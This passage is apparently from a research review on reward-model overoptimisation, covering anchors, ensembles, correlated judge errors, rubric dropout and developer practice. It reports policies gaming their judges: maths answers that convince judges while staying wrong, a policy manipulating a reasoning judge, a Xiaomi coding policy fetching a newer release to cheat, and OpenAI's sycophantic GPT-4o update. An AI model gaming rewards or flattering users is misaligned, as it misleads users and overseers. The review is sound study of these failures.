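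Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 76.7% when training included new answers from one policy, and to 77.3% with answers from another. More training on existing preference data alone raised it to 76.4%, so the new answers added 0.3 and 0.9 points respectively.

The choice of anchor mattered more than this small gain suggests. When Wang and colleagues replaced the prediction with the actual average score of each group of answers, accuracy fell to about 69%. A likely reason is that some answers must fall below the group's average even when every answer is good. In one example, the policy had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. It answered "Color cinematography" once and "Color motion-picture photography" another time. These answers scored 7.47 and 7.72, above the predicted average of 5.38, so both counted as good. If the anchor had been the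 average of these two scores, the lower-scoring answer would have counted as bad even though it was correct.

This is a little puzzling, because the component is trained to predict those same group averages. If it predicted them perfectly, the method would be almost identical to the failed version. Its success may depend on the predictions being somewhat wrong, and nobody has tested whether this would hold with larger models or longer training.

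This method also can't reveal a reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates needless apologies, answers containing them will tend to score above the prediction and be treated as good examples. Training on the new answers may make the model's scores more consistent, but the answers contain no information about what people want.

Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that has a similar weakness. It retrains the reward model on the policy's answers, using synthetic labels. In three of four comparisons, the resulting policies did worse than those trained against a frozen reward model. In one summarisation test, the average win rate was 57.1% with retraining and 62.9% without it, though the policy trained against the frozen model had trained for longer, which may explain part of the gap.

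Wang and colleagues got their best results on one instruction-following benchmark by training a new policy against the improved reward model. The new policy's win rate was 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy that had trained alongside the reward model and 51.7% for one trained against the original reward model. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that a policy benefits from starting again.

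### Choosing an anchor

| Anchor | New information it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the policy's latest answers | What people think of those answers | Expensive, and people can share the policy's mistakes |
| Answers that a program can check | Whether each result is correct | Available for few tasks, and silent about quality beyond correctness |
| Existing examples with known preferences | None about new kinds of answers, but a fixed standard for comparison | May miss new flaws and hold the policy to the level of the examples |
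| The reward model's own average score | None | Can reinforce the reward model's errors |

Human labels are the most widely useful anchor, and the only one here that Baldo and colleagues could use to check whether psychologists dislike the replies their method penalises. But labels are slow to collect. Within a few hundred updates, Su and colleagues' generator was producing videos that its reward model couldn't score reliably, which was too soon for people to watch and compare new videos at each stage. Developers can use old examples between rounds of labelling, as long as they eventually check whether those examples still represent what the policy produces.

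Checkable answers, where they exist, take few resources to use and are independent of the policy. But a maths solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Anchoring a reward model only to such checks does not train it to detect these problems.

### Updating on a schedule or when needed

Developers also have to decide when to update. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training the model that writes its grading criteria, switching when the rewards indicate a need. Switching on a fixed schedule instead lowered the policy's average score on eight benchmarks to 71.3, and switching at random lowered it to 71.4. A version that kept the reward-based switching but removed another part of the method scored 72.1, so good timing seems to add about a point.

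Mandatory audit rotation follows a fixed schedule, and here a fixed schedule did no better than a random one. The early partner changes that Gipper and colleagues studied were more likely after outside inspectors found a fault. A developer who relies on the reward model's own scores rather than outside checks may update too late, because those scores keep rising during overoptimisation.

*ARCO* adds a delay before the evaluator's scores influence the policy. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from the final results of its tasks, while the evaluator trains on the same attempts, which gives it time to catch up. Partner shadowing in audit firms works in much the same way.

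## Replacing one judge with another or combining several

Developers can also replace a reward model or judge with another, or combine several, without collecting new labels. This helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes, and in experiments they often make the same ones. However, a strong judge still catches many exploits that worked on a weak one.

### Ensembles of reward models

The early experiments combined reward models instead of replacing them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seeds, which changed the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. The researchers tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

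combined score = average − λ × variance

Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer wins on the average score, by 2 to 1.5. It loses on the lowest score, by 1 to 1.5, and on the average minus λ times the variance, by 0 to 1.5 when λ = 0.5. The last two methods therefore protect better against a single badly flawed reward model.

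In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Of the three, only averaging still led to overoptimisation with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, but a single reward model needed one 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers also reduces overoptimisation, and this takes less computation than several separate models.

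In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

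For Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. These figures may be too high because the larger reward model used to judge the summaries was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation by a separate language model showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

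Some errors survived even in the more varied ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. The separately pretrained models were still trained on samples of the same text collection and on the same preferences, so they could all wrongly score much longer summaries as much better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges on any bias that the members share.

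### How often judges make the same mistakes

Prompted judges from different companies might seem to offer more variety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much. They asked judges to choose between pairs of answers with known labels and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. The number of independent judges that n such judges are worth is then

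n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main group had ten judges, made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models hardly helped, since the correlation among three of Google's Gemini models was no higher. The errors of strong judges and open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07.

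*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, though the effect of sharing a developer or base architecture was clearer.

Some of the correlation among strong judges may come from mistakes in the labels. Suppose three judges each disagree with 8% of the labels, and half of those labels are wrong. If all three disagree with every wrong label but their real errors are independent, the wrong labels alone produce a correlation of about 0.48 among them, and only about 0.1 between each of them and a judge that agrees with 66% of the labels. Both figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. They did check that label noise had little effect on their ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would matter much less for them than for strong judges.

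*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The paper lists shared training as a possible cause, but also disagreement among the human raters and their unstated conventions. Developers should therefore have people recheck a sample of the shared errors before concluding that a new judge has the old one's blind spots.

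### Whether a policy that fools one judge fools another

A replacement judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers may poorly predict whether it will catch what a policy has learned to exploit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems, using the model's own judgments as the reward. The judge saw each answer but not the correct solution. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

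Zhou then gave the policy's answers to other judges. The last column below shows the increase in wrong answers accepted as a share of the largest possible increase.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |

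Llama resisted best, but it still would have made a poor replacement because, after training, it accepted correct answers only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Zhou also trained the policy against a panel of three judges from different families, and all three had to accept an answer. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a fourth judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy the whole panel by making mistakes that convince a wider range of judges.

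This was a severe test, because Zhou had limited the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason at length, it got most problems right and gave far fewer wrong answers that could fool anyone.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less transfer. Wang trained small Qwen policies against several judges and used a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters to rescore wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On the scale of the table's last column, the exploits found against Qwen judges with 3 or 7 billion parameters scored 7% to 36% with Llama. Zhou's figure for Llama, 17%, falls in that range, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to, though they rescored somewhat different sets of answers. Exploits found against Wang's weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, perhaps because a policy can fool a judge that accepts nearly anything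 without becoming generally convincing.

The choice of successor matters a great deal. Late in training, Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had reached 37% on this scale, compared with 67% for a Llama judge of similar size and 85% for an OLMo judge. Similarly, when South Korean companies changed auditors, the benefit depended on whether they moved to a stronger firm.

### What a stronger judge can and can't fix

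Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used each judge to train a policy by checking the policy's answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. They then measured what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

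The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions of each type. For example, both often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A stronger judge is therefore a good replacement for a weak one, though its remaining errors may be of the same types.

Replacing a judge, even with a perfect one, can't fix a bad rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's answers when they didn't. The trained policy had become better at including what the rubric asked for, but its answers had become less accurate and less concise.

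Strong judges can also share a serious vulnerability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against small judges that had learned from a much larger gold judge. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies' gains collapsed under the gold judge. When a small judge reasoned first, one policy learned to manipulate it, and the same behaviour fooled the gold judge. That policy also won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, without writing better. The gold judge might have been vulnerable because the small judge had learned from its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training.

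Changing how a judge works can help more than changing the model. Zhou prompted one judge to check each answer by recomputing it, but it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the same model had to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. An auditor can similarly estimate the value of a warehouse's stock before looking at the managers' figure.

This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On coding tasks it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. It also works best when there is one correct answer to compare, so it helps less with essays or advice.

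### Changing the grading criteria at random

If a policy exploits whatever stays the same, making the evaluator less predictable might help. *Rubric Dropout* tests this by keeping the same judge but hiding a random 30% or 50% of the grading criteria, chosen anew at each training step. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

These are the average scores from a stronger judge late in training, on medical and science questions that the policy hadn't trained on.

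| Policy size | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, half ignored | Science, all criteria | Science, half ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score during training, but it slowed the later decline. For the largest policy on science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria and 16.4 with half ignored.

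Most of these results come from one training run each. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, which had two runs with half the criteria ignored. The first scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, a difference that would erase the whole improvement in the table. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences are weak evidence.

Similar criteria can undermine the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary, and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, at least one still counts 75% of the time. The researchers therefore also grouped similar criteria and kept or ignored each group as a whole. This raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, however, relies on the weaker of the two medical runs, and it shrinks to less than one point when both runs of each method are averaged.

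Ignoring some criteria at each step doesn't remove the incentive to exploit them, because a trick that satisfies a flawed criterion still earns a reward whenever that criterion counts. It mainly makes the reward noisier, especially for an answer that depends on a single criterion. The judge's own errors also stay the same from step to step, so the method is closer to having one auditor check different accounts each year than to changing auditors.

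No published experiment appears to have rotated whole judges on a schedule and compared the result with keeping one judge. A good test would train policies against judge A alone, judge B alone, the average of both, and A and B in alternation. Comparing the last two would show whether alternating has any benefit over averaging. Switching at every step should work much like averaging, with more noise. Under slower rotation, the policy would have time to exploit A before the switch, and training against B would discourage the resulting habits only if B scored them lower than the alternatives. For instance, if B gave responses the same score with or without needless apologies, the policy could keep making them.

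### Putting two judges' scores on the same scale

A replacement judge may also use a different scale. In Wang's experiments, the judges' raw scales differed by about a factor of ten. Wang had each judge score the same sample of answers and used the results to convert that judge's raw scores to a common scale from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented example with five anchor answers, which both the old judge and the new one have graded.

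| Anchor answer | Old judge | New judge | New score on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 55 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 70 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 65 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 85 | 8 |

The old scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The new ones have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. To match both, the developers use

converted score = 5 + (2/10) × (new score − 70)

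A later answer that gets 80 from the new judge therefore gets 7 on the old scale. Without the conversion, the gaps between scores would be five times as large, and a KL penalty of the same strength would restrain the policy only a fifth as much. Fixed deductions have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, one reward model's scores averaged about 1 late in training and another's about 12, yet the method deducted 0.5 per flaw from both. How severe a 0.5 deduction is depends on how widely each model's scores vary.

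The old judge ranks C above B and the new one ranks B above C. The conversion can't reverse either ranking because it only changes the scale. This is useful because the new judge doesn't take on the old judge's ranking. The developers would still need human labels to decide which judge to trust.

Five anchors are enough for an illustration, but developers would need many more in practice, including recent answers from the policy. Even then, one formula may not suit every prompt, because preference labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

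Some training methods subtract the average score of the answers to a prompt and divide by the standard deviation. This removes any difference of scale between judges as long as one judge scores all the answers to that prompt, so the scores need no conversion before the policy update. Developers still need a common scale to average judges' scores, keep a fixed passing score or compare progress before and after changing judges.

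Developers who replace a judge also have to check the new one's accuracy. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) requires them to repeat all four stages of its validation procedure, and warns that even a new version of the same judge can change the results.

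## What developers report about refreshing reward models in released systems

In 2022 and 2023, the AI developers Anthropic and Meta collected new preference labels roughly every week and kept training new reward models on them. More recent technical reports describe more varied practices. Moonshot AI updates its judge throughout training, while Amazon and Xiaomi keep theirs fixed and limit what a policy can exploit. Hardly any developer has tested whether its practice works, but Anthropic ran one controlled comparison, which favoured the newer labels.

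### Anthropic's weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. At first the replies came from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Later, for about five weeks, they came from policies trained against the latest reward model, with a new policy roughly every week.

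In each round, Anthropic mixed the new labels with the old ones, trained a new reward model, and then trained a new policy instead of continuing with the last one. Wolf and colleagues' experiments later supported the same choices. Anthropic also showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the replies varied.

The developers ran the new rounds because the reward models became less reliable at high scores. On ordinary test pairs, the helpfulness model's predicted probabilities matched people's choices very well. But accuracy dropped when both replies had high scores, and a policy learns to write high-scoring replies. Some of that drop is unavoidable because two very good replies are hard to tell apart.

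Bai and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly. They split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. Early in training both models gave similar scores, but later the scores from the unused model fell behind. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both models share, and learning from the same crowdworkers could have given them the same errors.

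People clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a fairer test with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons of replies. The first model's comparisons all used the earliest model's replies, while the second's were split evenly between the earliest model's replies, best-of-n replies (usually the best of 16) and the weekly policies' replies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is valuable support for the retraining experiments described earlier, because real people supplied the labels and the policy was almost six times as large as any in those experiments.

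The comparison leaves some doubt about what caused the gain. Only a third of the mixed labels came from the weekly policies, so best-of-n selection may account for part of it. The prompts also differed, because each policy trained on prompts from its own set of labels. And Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the newer labels better.

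New labels couldn't fix the labellers' own mistakes, such as crowdworkers' frequent preference for replies containing web links that didn't work.

Anthropic had a different problem with safety. At one stage, many of the policies it trained recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the safety data, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like. More labels of that kind wouldn't have helped much. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

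### Llama 2 and the meaning of 63% accuracy

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger effort, in which Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of policy training, Meta gathered labels on the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate. It also kept training the reward model on public preference data from other projects, having seen no harm from it.

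Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table gives their accuracy on Meta's own test pairs, grouped by how strongly the labeller preferred the better answer.

| Labeller's view of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
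| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Close pairs, which people also disagree about, lowered the helpfulness model's overall accuracy to 63%, where random guessing would get 50%. The same model scored 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80% on a public set from Stanford. Anthropic's final reward model showed a similar pattern, scoring 74% on pairs from the earliest model, 70% on best-of-n pairs and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies.

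A reward model's accuracy on the newest labels can fall even while the model is improving, because the pairs get harder as the policy gets better. A developer can check whether a refresh helped by testing the old and new reward models on the same recent pairs.

The third version of Meta's policy was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. Meta had trained it only on the best answers from the version just before, and fixed the problem by adding back top answers from all earlier versions. Meta reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures. The problem came from the policy's training examples rather than the reward model, but the fix resembles Wolf and colleagues' best method, which was to keep every old label.

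To watch for overoptimisation, Meta also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two kinds of score hadn't diverged, and Meta suggested that its regular reward model updates might be the reason. That may be right, but testing it would require training a second policy against a reward model that Meta never updated.

Meta conceded that its own reward models might be biased towards its own policy, so it brought in outside judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest Llama 2 beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using different prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which gives a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The two win rates aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to keep people in the final check, however often developers refresh the reward model.

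### Cheaper habits in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats regular reward model updates as normal in production. *CARE* (2026) calls fresh human feedback the standard remedy for exploitation, "though costly and slow". Several developers have found ways to avoid that cost.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) judges its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, comparing them in pairs against written criteria, some of which target known exploits. Moonshot first trained the model as a critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable results. Moonshot expects the improved judgment to carry over to tasks whose results can't be checked.

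That expectation is the weak point, because the experiments with checkable anchors described earlier mostly tested evaluators on tasks whose results could also be checked. The critic may well get better at judging creative writing too, since the same model is both critic and policy and gets more capable as it trains. But using one model for both also makes the critic likely to share the policy's blind spots.

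NVIDIA relied on a stronger evaluator instead of a newer one. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a reward model with 235 billion parameters that reasons about two answers before scoring them. It cited research that such models generalise better than ordinary reward models and so are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same recipe and preference data for a different policy. Meta, by contrast, thought it important to label each new policy's own answers. NVIDIA's approach is much cheaper, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy learned to fool a judge that reasoned first, which is a warning against relying on this approach for long training runs.

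*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. For the last stage, Amazon used an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, and collected no new labels. The stages with the least exploitable rewards came first and the learned reward model came last, which gives the policy less time to exploit it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also leaves training on human preferences until after its other reinforcement learning. Amazon then shipped the checkpoint from iteration 29. Meta trained its policies for 200 to 400 iterations, although an iteration isn't the same amount of training in both projects.

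Because the reward model stayed the same, Chang and colleagues changed the prompts to suit it. With one set of varied and complex prompts, the reward model couldn't score answers reliably, and the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. An unfiltered set from Anthropic's 2022 project made the policy worse at coding. They settled on 75,815 prompts from the Anthropic set after removing defective examples. Developers rarely report such failures, so this account is helpful.

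The last stage raised the policy's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these comparisons, so the gains can't have come just from exploiting quirks peculiar to Skywork. Amazon's check during training was weaker. It used a separate set of prompts, but Skywork scored those answers too, so an answer that exploited Skywork would also have scored well there.

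Xiaomi keeps its grader steady and repairs the tasks. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a version of the model from before reinforcement learning grades the open-ended parts of professional tasks, which Xiaomi says supports stable scoring. Xiaomi also regularly inspects the policy's attempts for cheating. In one coding task, the policy was supposed to fix a bug in an old version of a program, but it installed a newer release and looked there for the fix.

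A new judge would be an odd remedy for that, because the tests were working and the policy had access to the answer. Xiaomi cut off network access and deleted leftover files that could reveal solutions. Before training, it also had a separate agent search for exploits, and closed gaps until the agent found no more. It continued the inspections because a policy may find shortcuts that the agent missed.

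### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A technical report normally describes a model that its developer was happy to release. If a new reward model ruins a training run, the developer can return to an earlier version and never mention it, so the published record probably makes refreshing look safer than it is. The record probably also understates the risk of keeping a reward model too long, because developers can just as easily leave out a run that collapsed against an old one. Anthropic trained a second full-size policy only for comparison, but developers do not often do this. Agreement among these reports is therefore weak evidence that any of their practices is best.

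OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is an exception, because the public used the model before the company recognised the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

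OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

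An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. If the ratings count for 20% of the total reward, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.68. A second new signal with the same scores as the ratings would be just as harmless if added alone at 20%. But with both added, the primary signal counts for only 60%, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.68. The real update was more complicated, since not every change was a reward signal.

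This is a drawback of changing an evaluator, even when the old one is kept. The primary signal still rewarded frank answers, but it no longer had enough weight to decide the outcome. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The old mix of rewards had kept flattery down, so the company had little reason to create one and could weaken that restraint without noticing. A new auditor can make the same mistake by dropping a check that seems pointless because it never finds anything.

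OpenAI's other tests had mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small trial with real users was positive, and the company gave more weight to the trial. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just started using as a reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a policy trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses those ratings.

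Scoring the old and new policies' answers with the primary signal alone before release would be an easy precaution. A drop in the score would have been a warning, though improvements elsewhere could have hidden it in an average. OpenAI had a saved copy of the previous model to return to, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.
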